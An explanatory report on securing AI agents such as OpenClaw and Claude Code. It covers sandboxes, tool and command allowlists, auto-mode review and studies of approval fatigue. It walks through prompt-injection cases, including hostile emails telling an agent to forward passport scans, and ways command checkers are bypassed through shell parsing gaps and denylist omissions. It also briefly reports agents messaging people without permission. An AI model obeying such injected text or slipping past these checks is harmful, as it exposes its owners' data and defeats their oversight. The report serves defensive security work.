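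Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text given to the model. OpenClaw's developers close reports that show only a successful prompt injection, so the low count doesn't mean that injection is rare. It mostly reflects cases in which something else in the software also failed.

### What users and developers reported

Advisories describe flaws in code and contain little about how people set up their assistants. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) looked at reports from users and developers instead.

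The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, covering January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also took 358 problem reports labelled as security issues from OpenClaw's official GitHub page and kept 180. Two reviewers assessed each item separately, and another researcher settled disagreements.

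The researchers then labelled the 342 reports using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could receive several labels, and there were 521 in total. Access problems were the largest group, with 184 labels (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive information with 96 (18.4%) and injection with 87 (16.7%).

Besides pairing and allowlists, the access group includes Gateways left open to the internet, weak passwords, and agents that went beyond what their owners wanted. One Reddit user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. An identity check might not have prevented that, because the agent may have been working for the right person.

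The method for finding Reddit posts was sensible but could have missed some. Akhond and colleagues checked several hundred posts that the models had rejected and found no relevant ones, but samples of that size can't rule out a miss rate of half a percent. Across roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that rate would mean about 120 missing reports, compared with the 162 the study kept. The researchers therefore treat their counts as minimums.

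The study also did not test whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and people may post about a danger they have only read about. It leaves out companies' private incidents and failures that nobody noticed. So it is useful for seeing what worries OpenClaw users, but 35.3% is not the proportion of installations, or even of reports, with an access problem.

The replies on Reddit contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The most common was to give the agent less access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). Akhond and colleagues see this as a sign that users are making up for the lack of safeguards the software should include by default.

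### The Trail of Bits audit

The security company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw later in 2026 as part of a programme with OpenAI. Its engineers use AI models to look for flaws in open-source software, and they found hundreds of bugs in the programme's first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). AI tools can also produce convincing false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review the findings before passing them to a project's maintainers, then help write and test repairs.

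A security audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account. None was critical, 2 were high severity, 16 were medium and 6 were low. The developers fixed all the findings that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, a long-term support release.

Several recurring causes of vulnerabilities involved failures after OpenClaw had identified someone. The limits on that person did not always carry over to the later steps of a request. OpenClaw also sometimes had several internal names for the same thing and treated it inconsistently as a result. In other cases, it checked permission for one resource or action and then used a different one.

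Access can also change while an agent is working. If an owner removes Bob's approval during a long task, the check made when Bob started it is out of date. The audit showed that OpenClaw must keep rechecking permissions during a task so that removing someone takes effect immediately.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how much safer OpenClaw had become since the spring, because one team's audit isn't directly comparable with several months of reports from many researchers. OpenClaw discloses that OpenAI, which runs the programme, also employs OpenClaw's creator and supports the project with inference (running AI models). Those ties are a reason to want further audits, though Trail of Bits is a separate company and did find serious flaws.

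### When the owner's lists overlap

An assistant can also admit the wrong person when the code works as designed. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026 and found separate rules for the whole installation, for one agent, for a session and for a tool. Complex precedence rules determine which setting applies. The researchers warn that this makes policies hard to understand, and that owners may weaken protections to make the assistant easier to use.

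OpenClaw accepts senders from both its configuration and its saved pairings, so an owner could easily fail to remove someone's access completely. If the owner deleted a former flatmate's entry from the configuration but left the pairing approval in place, the flatmate could still message the assistant. The flatmate might also remain on a group's list.

Developers also have trouble with these combinations. The Twitch plugin had a list of permitted user IDs and a separate setting for permitted roles, such as moderator. OpenClaw's documentation presented the ID list as a strict limit. But if the owner left the roles blank, the plugin let in anyone who mentioned the assistant, even if the ID list was filled in correctly.

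Another case, which Akhond and colleagues took from GitHub, involved three interacting controls: the network address on which the Gateway accepted connections, its checks for local connections, and the permissions it gave to paired devices. Checking each setting separately may miss this kind of problem.

OpenClaw's security audit command can find some risky settings, but it can't determine whom the owner meant to approve. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an automated audit can miss a mistake when the written policy is valid but differs from what the owner wanted. The forgotten flatmate would look like any other approved sender. A page showing everything an account may do, and which setting allows it, would make such mistakes easier to catch.

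## OpenClaw: tool limits and an optional sandbox

Even when OpenClaw identifies every sender correctly, hostile text can reach the model in an email or on a web page. How much damage that text can do depends on which tools the agent has and where they run. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* treats these as separate controls. The tool policy sets which tools an agent can call, and the sandbox sets where they run.

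### Tool allowlists

An owner can give an agent an allowlist of tools, a list of denied tools, or both. If the allowlist contains any tools, the Gateway blocks all others. It also blocks any tool that appears on both lists. A misled model may still try to call a blocked tool, but the Gateway won't run it.

The Gateway applies several of these lists in order, starting with a profile, which is a preset such as "coding" or "messaging". It then applies the rules for the whole installation, the particular agent and, if one is running, the sandbox. A later list can remove tools but can't restore any that an earlier one denied, except that an agent's own profile replaces the general one and may allow more tools. Combining lists this way is safer than OpenClaw's handling of senders, where a match in either the configuration or the saved pairings lets someone in.

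The tool policy allows or denies tools by name, so denying only the tools for writing and editing files doesn't make an agent read-only. If the agent can still run shell commands, it can use them to change or delete files, as OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns. To make the agent read-only, the owner must also deny the command tool or have a sandbox block changes to the files.

### A personal agent and a family agent

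One Gateway can run several agents with different tools. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* describes an owner with a personal assistant and a "Family Bot". The personal assistant has every tool and runs directly on the owner's computer. The Family Bot answers one WhatsApp group from inside a sandbox, where it can read files and reply in the current conversation. It can't run commands, edit files or use a browser.

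A cousin might forward a message to the family group without noticing that it contains instructions to find the owner's bank statements and send them to a stranger. If the Family Bot follows the instructions, it finds only the files in its own workspace (the folder an agent works in), and it can't write to anyone outside the group. The personal assistant could have opened the statements and sent them.

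The Gateway chooses the agent by chat ID, so nothing written in a message can redirect that message to the personal assistant. The Family Bot also lacks tools to contact other agents. This separation seems more useful than instructing a single agent to behave differently with each audience, because it still works when the model misidentifies who is asking.

### Where a command runs

OpenClaw's sandbox is normally a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes on the same computer, but the owner can use a remote machine instead. The Gateway stays outside the sandbox, and only the tools for commands and files, and optionally a browser, run inside it. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says this setup is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits the damage from a model's mistakes.

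The sandbox has three modes. When it is off, tools run on the host, the computer that runs the Gateway. In "all" mode, every session runs in a sandbox. In "non-main" mode, every session except the agent's main one runs in a sandbox. Direct messages go to the main session by default.

The middle mode protects group chats, but it doesn't always protect against hostile email. If OpenClaw's automatic Gmail connection delivers a hostile email, the email gets its own session and is therefore sandboxed. If the owner instead asks for a summary of new mail in their usual chat, the same email enters the main session, where commands run on the host. An owner worried about prompt injection should probably choose "all".

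If a command from the model doesn't specify where to run, OpenClaw runs it in the sandbox if one is active and on the host otherwise. If the command specifies a sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw rejects it. OpenClaw also rejects commands that specify the host while a sandbox is active, unless the owner has configured commands to run on the host.

Elevated mode deliberately lets commands run on the host, outside the sandbox, for senders the owner has listed. The model can request this mode in those senders' sessions, so a prompt injection could mislead it into doing so. Owners who rely on the sandbox to contain injections should leave elevated mode disabled.

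With the sandbox off, the workspace is only the folder where commands start. Parvez Mohammed tested this on a Mac mini with a small local model and OpenClaw version 2026.9.3. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his article, the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's audit command rated web access without a sandbox as a critical problem.

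### The defaults in late 2026

The first three defaults below come from OpenClaw's October and November 2026 documentation. The container settings come from its July documentation and apply only after the owner turns the sandbox on.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | Tools run on the host |
| Command mode | Full | Host commands run without approval prompts |
| Messages between agents | On | Any agent with the right tools can message any other |
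| Container's network | None | Commands inside can't contact outside addresses |
| Container's access to the agent's workspace | None | Tools see a separate, isolated workspace |

TechSpot reported that version 2.0 (2026.8.1) left the sandbox off. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) reports that Mohammed found the label "Default (Full Access)" in the interface of version 2026.9.3. An owner can switch to a stricter mode, which may use a command allowlist, human approval or a reviewing model.

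By November, a team could also give a member a role that requires a sandbox. In sessions that member creates, commands can't use elevated mode to run outside the sandbox, and OpenClaw blocks them if the sandbox fails to start. This role is optional, but it offers a stronger guarantee than the ordinary setting.

### Why OpenClaw doesn't ask first

OpenClaw's developers assume that everyone who shares a Gateway is trusted. On that assumption, the person giving instructions could already run any command on the computer, so instructing the assistant gives them no new power. The developers call running commands without asking for approval "intentional UX".

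The setting also suits the work people give a personal assistant. The OpenClaw team's announcement of version 2.0 describes an owner who asks the assistant to find out which iPad they bought for their father and tell their brother. The assistant has to search the owner's email for the receipt and then send a message. If it stopped for approval at each step, the owner might as well do the job themselves. If it ran overnight, nobody would be awake to approve the steps.

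In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) criticise OpenClaw for combining extensive privileges with too little protection. They argue that many users don't recognise the dangers, can't find clear instructions for reducing them, and lack the skills to follow the ones they do find. An optional sandbox gives little protection to users who don't know what a container is.

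They also cite a test by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default defences succeeded in only 17% of cases on average across 47 attack scenarios. The test predates version 2.0, so the figure may not describe current releases. Indirect injection and attempts to escape a sandbox were the hardest attacks to stop, so the sandbox may also offer only limited protection.

The researcher Shea-Blymyer similarly told Fortune (2026) in February that average users were unlikely to understand the security problems fully. He thought the tension was fundamental, because giving an agent more access makes it both more interesting and more dangerous.

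OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes approval prompts as a way to reduce accidental execution, and the project says they were never meant to isolate an attacker. An approved command can still change any file its environment permits. For stronger protection, the developers recommend a sandbox or a separate computer.

That is a good answer about prompts, but it also strengthens the case for turning the sandbox on. The developers have a practical reason to leave it off. A new user would need Docker and a prepared container image, and with the sandbox's default settings the assistant couldn't install software or see its usual workspace. Many people would probably give up or turn the sandbox off without understanding it.

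A better default might be to sandbox only the agents that read material from strangers. Users could still have an unrestricted assistant for their own files, and they wouldn't need to understand prompt injection before connecting an inbox. OpenClaw would have to set up two agents where most people expect one, but the developers could probably hide much of that work, since they already simplified installation in version 2.0.

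OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind with the sandbox from Codex, automatic review of actions and separate controls on agents' identities, rather than relying on the model alone. A company with security staff can build such a system more easily than a parent who wants help with school emails.

### The reader agent, step by step

The version 2.0 announcement suggests having the assistant watch an inbox for emails from a child's school and send a Telegram message when homework is due. An attacker could send an email that looks like a school newsletter but contains instructions for the assistant to find and forward scans of the family's passports.

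OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted mail to a separate reader agent. For this family, the arrangement would work as follows:

1. The email arrives, and the Gmail connection opens a new session for it. The owner has routed these sessions to the reader agent.
2. The reader runs in a sandbox with one tool, which reads files in its own isolated workspace. It can't send email, run commands or browse the web.
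3. The reader's model processes the newsletter, including the hostile instructions, and writes a short summary.
4. OpenClaw passes the summary to the main agent, which has the owner's usual tools.
5. The main agent tells the owner on Telegram that homework is due on Friday.

If an allowlist leaves an agent with no usable tools, OpenClaw treats this as a mistake by the owner and stops before sending anything to the model. The owner should therefore check that a reader agent's allowlist includes at least one harmless tool.

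Even if the instructions fool the reader agent, the attacker can reach the passports only through its summary. The summary would have to repeat the request in a way that also fools the main agent.

The summary can also be false without containing any instructions. The newsletter might claim that the school has changed its bank account and needs payment for a trip. If the reader summarised this accurately and the main agent passed it on, the owner would receive the scam from their own assistant and might trust it more than the original email.

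OpenClaw lets every pair of agents message each other by default, so the owner should list the reader and the main agent as the only permitted pair. This prevents a misled reader from messaging other agents on the same Gateway, such as a work agent. But the list doesn't check the content of messages, so the reader can still send anything to the main agent.

An owner who only wants summaries could turn off messaging between agents and read the reader agent's output directly. This is safer because the main agent would never receive the text, but the owner would have to add the homework date to the calendar themselves.

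The separation can also fail after the handoff. By default, an unsandboxed main agent can read the sandboxed reader's conversations, although the reader can't read those of other agents. If the owner asks exactly what the school wrote, the main agent might open the reader's conversation or the email itself. The hostile instructions would then be in the prompt of the agent that can access the passports.

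To prevent this, the owner could restrict access to other sessions. OpenClaw applies that setting to the whole Gateway, so the restriction might disrupt other work the agents share. The owner would also have to keep the main agent out of the inbox, which would rule out tasks such as finding a receipt. The reader arrangement works best when the task ends with a summary.

### Marking text as untrusted

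OpenClaw puts markers around outside text, records that the source is external, and sometimes adds a longer security notice. It does the same with text from attached documents. The Gateway extracts that text on the owner's own computer, but being handled by a trusted program doesn't make the text trustworthy.

The owner can disable this wrapping for some automatic inputs, including Gmail. OpenClaw advises owners to leave it on in normal use, and to isolate the agent if they turn it off temporarily for testing.

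Labels help a model recognise that an instruction came from a stranger, without removing any useful capability. But they only work if the model acts on them. If an agent with an email tool follows the newsletter's instruction to forward the passports, the Gateway receives a properly formed request for a permitted tool and carries it out.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that labels alone will be enough. An attacker can write in the style of a user's request, and the owner can't make strangers write differently.

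If the owner removes the email tool, the Gateway refuses the request regardless of how the model interprets the newsletter. The agent then cannot send legitimate email either, so removing tools suits an agent that only reads content better than a general assistant. The restriction fails if the agent keeps another tool that can send email, such as an unrestricted command tool with network access.

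### NemoClaw

NemoClaw, an added layer for OpenClaw that the chipmaker NVIDIA announced at its 2026 GTC conference, provides some of these protections, according to United Nations University. It sets up OpenClaw with a sandbox and a security policy, so the owner doesn't have to build them from OpenClaw's separate settings.

The installer uses OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026), the installer restricts where the agent can write files and which network addresses it can contact, and Linux features enforce these limits. The installer also routes all requests to language models through OpenShell.

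The network policy is an allowlist. If the agent tries to contact a host that isn't on it, OpenShell intercepts the request and shows it to the operator in a terminal. The operator can approve the host for the current session. A permanent change requires editing the policy file and running the setup again, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026).

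The owner chooses one of three tiers during setup. "Restricted" allows minimal access, while the default, "Balanced", adds sources of software and AI models and a search service. "Open" also allows services such as Slack, Discord, Jira and Outlook. This approach is more permissive than OpenClaw's own container, which starts with no network access, but an assistant that can't reach online services would be little use to most people.

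The approval step is most useful against unfamiliar addresses. If an agent summarising a school newsletter tries to contact a host the operator doesn't recognise, the operator has good reason to refuse. A rule that names only the host is less useful against an attacker who uses a service the agent already needs. For example, NVIDIA's default list in April included GitHub, where an agent can download public code but may also be able to publish files if it has an account.

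Telegram was also on the default list, although NVIDIA described it as an addition in the "Open" tier. An owner who wants to block Telegram is safer checking the policy file than relying on the tier's name.

### What a misled agent can do inside the sandbox

A sandbox around the agent's tools doesn't necessarily stop it from sending messages. The Family Bot's container has no network by default, but the bot can still reply on WhatsApp because the Gateway delivers its messages from outside the container. If the owner gives a sandboxed assistant broader permission to send messages, an injected instruction could make it ask the owner's friends for money or send them a malicious link, even though its commands still run inside the container.

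NemoClaw has the same problem if its network policy allows Telegram. The connection goes to an approved host, and the assistant uses an account it is supposed to use. Someone would have to check the recipient and the message to recognise the misuse.

The owner can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to replies in the current conversation, as in the Family Bot example. The agent could still send an unwanted message there, but it couldn't start a conversation with someone else. Giving the agent a separate account also helps, because friends are less likely to mistake its messages for the owner's.

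A sandbox that lets the agent edit its usual workspace doesn't protect the files there. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tan and colleagues planted lasting malicious instructions in OpenClaw's workspace over several steps. The attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against leading models that had strongly resisted injection in a single message. Read-only access would prevent such edits, but the agent could no longer save its work in the workspace.

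An owner can also enable an option that lets sandboxed commands use a managed GitHub account. A misled agent could then use that account's permissions without escaping from the container, so OpenClaw's security audit warns about every agent that has the option enabled.

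## Lists of commands an agent may run without asking

An owner can take away an agent's command tool altogether, but a coding agent needs that tool to test its work. A command allowlist is a finer control that lets the agent keep the tool but run only the listed commands without asking. Many agents also accept a denylist of commands to refuse.

### How Claude Code applies its rules

Claude Code runs a command that matches an allow rule, shows an approval prompt for one that matches an ask rule, and refuses one that matches a deny rule. According to Anthropic, the tool checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a broader deny rule.

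Suppose a developer working on a JavaScript project allows `npm test *`, sets an ask rule for `git push *` and denies `npm publish *`. The asterisk stands for any further text, or none. In Manual mode, where a person answers the prompts, these rules have the following results:

| Proposed command | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Run the project's tests | Runs |
| `git status` | List changed files | Runs, because Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands |
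| `npm install` | Download packages | Asks, because no rule matches |
| `git push` | Upload changes | Asks |
| `npm publish` | Release the package to the public | Refuses |
| `npm test && git push` | Run the tests, then upload if they pass | Asks |

The last command has two parts, and Claude Code checks each one separately. The whole command can run without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and an ask or deny rule applies if any part matches it.

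Other agents check the same lists in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. If a developer allows all git commands and adds an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code asks before uploading, but Docker's agent uploads without asking because it checks the allow rule first. A developer who copied these rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could lose the safeguard without noticing.

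A project's files can also contain rules for Claude Code. The deny and ask rules apply immediately because they only add restrictions, but the allow rules take effect only after the developer agrees to trust the folder. Otherwise, the files in a downloaded project could let Claude Code run commands without the developer's approval.

Developers can add their own scripts, called hooks, to inspect a command before any rules apply. According to Anthropic, its toolkit for building agents checks hooks first, then deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function supplied by the developer. A hook can block a command, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. A mod, which is a kind of add-on, can approve a command that a deny rule refuses, unless there is a business login or an organisation manages the settings.

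### What permission to run the tests includes

Suppose the developer asks Claude to fix a mistake in how the program calculates dates. Claude edits the code and asks to run `npm test`. The developer can approve the command once or tell Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test *`. If the developer chooses the second option, Claude Code saves an allow rule that covers the whole repository (the project's folder and its history) and still applies in later sessions.

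The rule lets Claude add arguments, such as the name of one test file, but not install packages or attach an unrelated command to the tests.

The effect of `npm test` depends on the project's files. The npm program looks up the test command in the project's `package.json` file and runs whatever it finds there, usually a test runner that executes the code in the project's test files. With the developer's permissions, that code can read the developer's other files, start programs and use the network.

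A deny rule on a password file wouldn't reliably protect it from the tests, because Claude Code's file rules cover Claude's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly.

The developer has therefore allowed whatever the test files and the packages they load do, now and after any later change. The command still matches the rule even if Claude edited one of those files a minute earlier or a stranger contributed it.

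Allowing the tests is still sensible in a familiar project, since an agent needs to run them to check its work. In an unfamiliar project, approving them each time adds less protection than it seems to, because the approval prompt shows the same two-word command whatever the tests contain.

### OpenClaw's command approvals

OpenClaw keeps a separate allowlist for each agent. Each entry identifies a program and can include a pattern for its arguments. The owner chooses a mode, which determines what happens to an unlisted command. In "allowlist" mode OpenClaw refuses the command, in "ask" mode it asks the owner, and in "auto" mode a model reviews the command and may refer it to a person. In "full" mode, the default, commands run whether or not they are listed, so the list doesn't restrict the agent until the owner changes the mode.

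If a command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach anyone, it refuses to run the command by default. This is safe, but it can halt an overnight task.

Entries can overlap, as lists of senders can. An owner might add an entry that lets Python run one particular script but forget an older entry that allows Python with any arguments. The older entry would still let the agent run other scripts without asking.

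In OpenClaw's allowlist mode, six simple text-processing programs can run without an allowlist entry, provided they only process text that another command passes to them. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* excludes several more versatile text tools because the software can't verify that they would stay within that limit.

### When the shell interprets a command differently

After approving a command, a coding agent normally passes its text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell may replace parts of the text before running it, for example with a stored value or a list of filenames. The checker has to predict the result, and if it predicts wrongly, the computer performs a different action from the one approved.

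In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested eight coding agents that work this way. Li gave each command to the agent's own checker, then ran it in an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. In several agents, the checker and the shell parsed the same text into different commands. Li also counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass command approval, of which 113 concerned OpenClaw.

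According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026), one flaw in OpenClaw let simple text-processing programs read files they were not supposed to access, because the checker examined the command before the shell expanded it. OpenClaw now makes the shell treat these programs' arguments as literal text.

OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, records a similar mismatch involving wrappers, programs that launch other programs. OpenClaw checked the inner program but could then run the original command with a different meaning, and an injected instruction could exploit the difference. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw interprets a command the same way when checking and running it, and refuses the command if it can't.

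In June 2026, the security company Adversa AI found text-based filters inadequate in ten of eleven open-source agents, according to *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It calls rules meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For instance, a rule limiting a download program to GitHub will miss ordinary variations of the same request. Anthropic recommends denying the download programs and letting Claude use its web-fetching tool for approved sites. If the restriction must hold, it recommends adding a network allowlist in the sandbox.

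### Programs that do more than their names suggest

Even a checker that parses a command correctly may fail to detect what the program will do. Li prepared 55 commands that used only programs from an allowlist for inspecting files, with arguments or settings that made those programs write files or start other programs. Each of the eight checkers approved between 9 and 47 of the commands. Li chose the commands to expose this weakness, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

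A checker would have to account for what each option of each listed program does to catch every such command. The agent Mistral Vibe had special checks for 15 programs and still approved 20 of the 55 commands.

An interpreter runs code written in a language such as Python, so an agent allowed to run one with any arguments can do anything that code can do on the computer. The OpenClaw project acknowledges that its approvals can't account for every way an interpreter may load code.

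Programs that launch other programs create the same problem. In Claude Code, a broad rule for a tool that runs commands inside a development environment covers any command passed to it. Anthropic advises writing a rule that names both the tool and the inner command. According to OSV, in earlier versions of OpenClaw, choosing "always allow" for a harmless command could save approval for the launching program instead of the program inside it. The fixed version saves approval for the inner program, or saves nothing if it can't identify that program safely.

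On Macs, an OpenClaw allowlist entry containing only a program's name could also match a different program with the same name in a local folder, according to OSV's *OpenClaw*. A bare name now matches only when the system finds the program through its usual search path, and an owner can list the program's full location instead.

### Comparing the remedies

Better parsing helps when the danger is visible in the command. Claude Code splits compound commands and asks for approval when it can't fully parse one. Li built a stricter checker, ShellPlan, which converts a command into a structured plan, checks that plan and starts the programs directly. It doesn't pass the text to a shell, which could interpret the command differently from the checker. ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 test commands with prohibited effects.

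Li's guarantee doesn't extend to npm, because npm runs the project's code. In a separate evaluation, Li let ShellPlan run pytest, a Python test runner, under rules that otherwise allowed only reading. Of 398 commands ShellPlan approved, 44 had effects outside those rules, and all 44 were test runs. Test runners routinely write caches, so many of these effects were probably harmless, but parsing the command could not have revealed them.

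Another remedy is to approve only exact commands. When an owner chooses "always allow" in OpenClaw, the saved entry covers only that command with the same arguments in the same folder, because `npm test` runs a different script in a different project. Entries saved before version 2026.8.1 lacked this restriction, and OpenClaw no longer accepts them. Claude Code's saved test rule allows a wider range of arguments, but a developer can require an exact match by writing a rule without an asterisk, like the build-command example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

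A command can stay exactly the same while a file it loads changes. When someone approves running a script directly, OpenClaw tries to record the script's contents and refuses to run the script if the contents change before it starts. It can't do this for a typical `npm test`, which may load many files. OpenClaw therefore refuses to run package scripts that need approval, and suggests using a sandbox or explicitly choosing to trust the command more broadly.

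That refusal will annoy people, but it is less misleading than a prompt that shows two words as if they were enough for the owner to judge what will happen. An owner who responds by adding npm to the allowlist has the same problem as the Claude Code user.

OpenClaw can also require approval for inline code (code written in the command itself), even when its interpreter is on the allowlist. Approving one such command doesn't approve later ones. This is a good use of an approval prompt because the reviewer can see the code. But the setting is off by default, some full-permission sessions skip it, and it doesn't cover code in a project's test files.

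### Allowlists and denylists

If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the developer gets an unnecessary prompt or refusal, but if a denylist omits a harmful one, the command may run. A newly installed program is on neither list, so an allowlist stops it while a denylist lets it run.

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often denylists have such gaps. They collected 1,709 lists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and looked at seven kinds of file operation, such as reading, copying and deleting. They used a language model to generate other commands with the same effect as the blocked ones, then ran each command in a sandbox to confirm that it did.

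Of the lists that blocked one way of performing an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% left another way available, depending on the operation. Blocking every way to read a file would have taken 217 more commands on average, compared with 54 for deleting one. Less common programs and versatile ones were more likely to be missing from the lists. Chen and Lin think developers often leave off versatile programs because they need them for other work.

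Their standard is strict, since they infer a list's purpose from what it blocks and consider the list incomplete if it misses even one other command that does the same thing. A developer who denies the usual command for deleting files may only want to prevent an accident, and the rule could work well for that. But an attacker who can influence which command the agent proposes needs only one omission to get around the list.

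Deny rules work best as exceptions within a short allowlist, such as refusing `npm publish` when other npm commands are allowed. They are more dependable when they remove a whole tool, because nobody has to anticipate how a command might be written.

### What narrow lists cost

A strict checker also stops harmless commands. Li gave seven of the agents' checkers similar read-only rules, then tested whether they would approve 161 commands that only read files and withhold approval from 316 that could do more.

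| Checker | Harmless commands interrupted | Other commands approved (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 1.9% | 53 |
| Roo Code | 2.5% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 2.5% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.7% | 39 |
| ShellPlan | 7.5% | 0 |
| Continue | 11.2% | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.4% | 2 |
| Codex | 23.0% | 2 |

At these rates, an agent that runs 200 harmless commands in a day would interrupt the user about 5 times with Roo Code and 46 times with Codex. People may stop reading prompts that arrive that often. Strictness alone doesn't explain the results, because Continue interrupted more than four times as often as Roo Code and still approved more of the commands it should have stopped.

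How much an allowlist hinders harmless work also depends on how the agent writes its commands. When Li replayed records of real coding work, ShellPlan approved 75% of the reading steps in one collection. It approved none of the 108 in another, where every command began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. When no person could approve exceptions, stronger models usually rewrote a refused command and finished the task. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 33 without it.

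### A sandbox beneath the list

A sandbox reduces the need for a perfect list. It restricts both a command and any programs it starts, so it can stop `npm test` from reading the developer's passwords whatever the test files contain. The list then mainly saves time by letting routine commands run without a prompt. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, most commands inside it run without asking by default, though an ask rule for a particular command such as `git push` still applies.

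The tests could still damage the project, but a developer can recover any work saved in version control. This is much better than relying on the list to protect the whole computer.

The sandbox must also stay on when a command matches the list. In the version of Codex that Li tested, the read-only sandbox alone prevented all 55 misleading inspection commands from changing files. With allow rules for the inspection programs, Codex approved 39 of the commands, and a match also turned the sandbox off. Li reported the flaw to OpenAI in November 2026 and recommends deciding approval and sandboxing separately, so that approving a command never loosens its sandbox.

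## Approval prompts and automatic review in Claude Code

A developer can't write a rule for every command in advance. At first, Claude Code asked the user about each command that no rule covered. Since August 2026, the default on a growing number of plans has been auto mode, which leaves most of these decisions to a classifier. The classifier is a second model that reviews the agent's proposed actions.

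### Prompts that people stop reading

When Claude Code launched, Claude could read files without asking but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the average user was a developer who could read a command and judge what it would do. Within weeks it saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

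Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of prompts. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users aren't necessarily careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, and a developer who read every prompt closely might also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but people turn down plans for many reasons besides danger.

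Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for an interpreter such as Python, which permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Without an automatic reviewer, many of these people would realistically have had no review of their commands.

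Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. Letting an agent run and interrupting it when needed can be a reasonable way to supervise it, if the user spots the problem before the command finishes.

### The study of 1,053 developers

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

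The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the remaining cases:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

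Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

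Anthropic paid for the study and published it to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have approved commands they would refuse on their own laptops, so 13.6% may well be too low for ordinary developers. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch than commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study also can't show how often Claude proposes such commands in real work. Still, better conditions would have to improve human performance more than sixfold to close the gap.

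### How auto mode decides

In an example Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, a developer asks Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's history. Claude lists the branches on the shared server and proposes to delete all those whose names match a pattern.

Claude Code first checks the developer's rules. If none applies, it allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder without running the classifier. The developer can review those edits later through version control. Nearly all other actions, including this deletion, go to the classifier.

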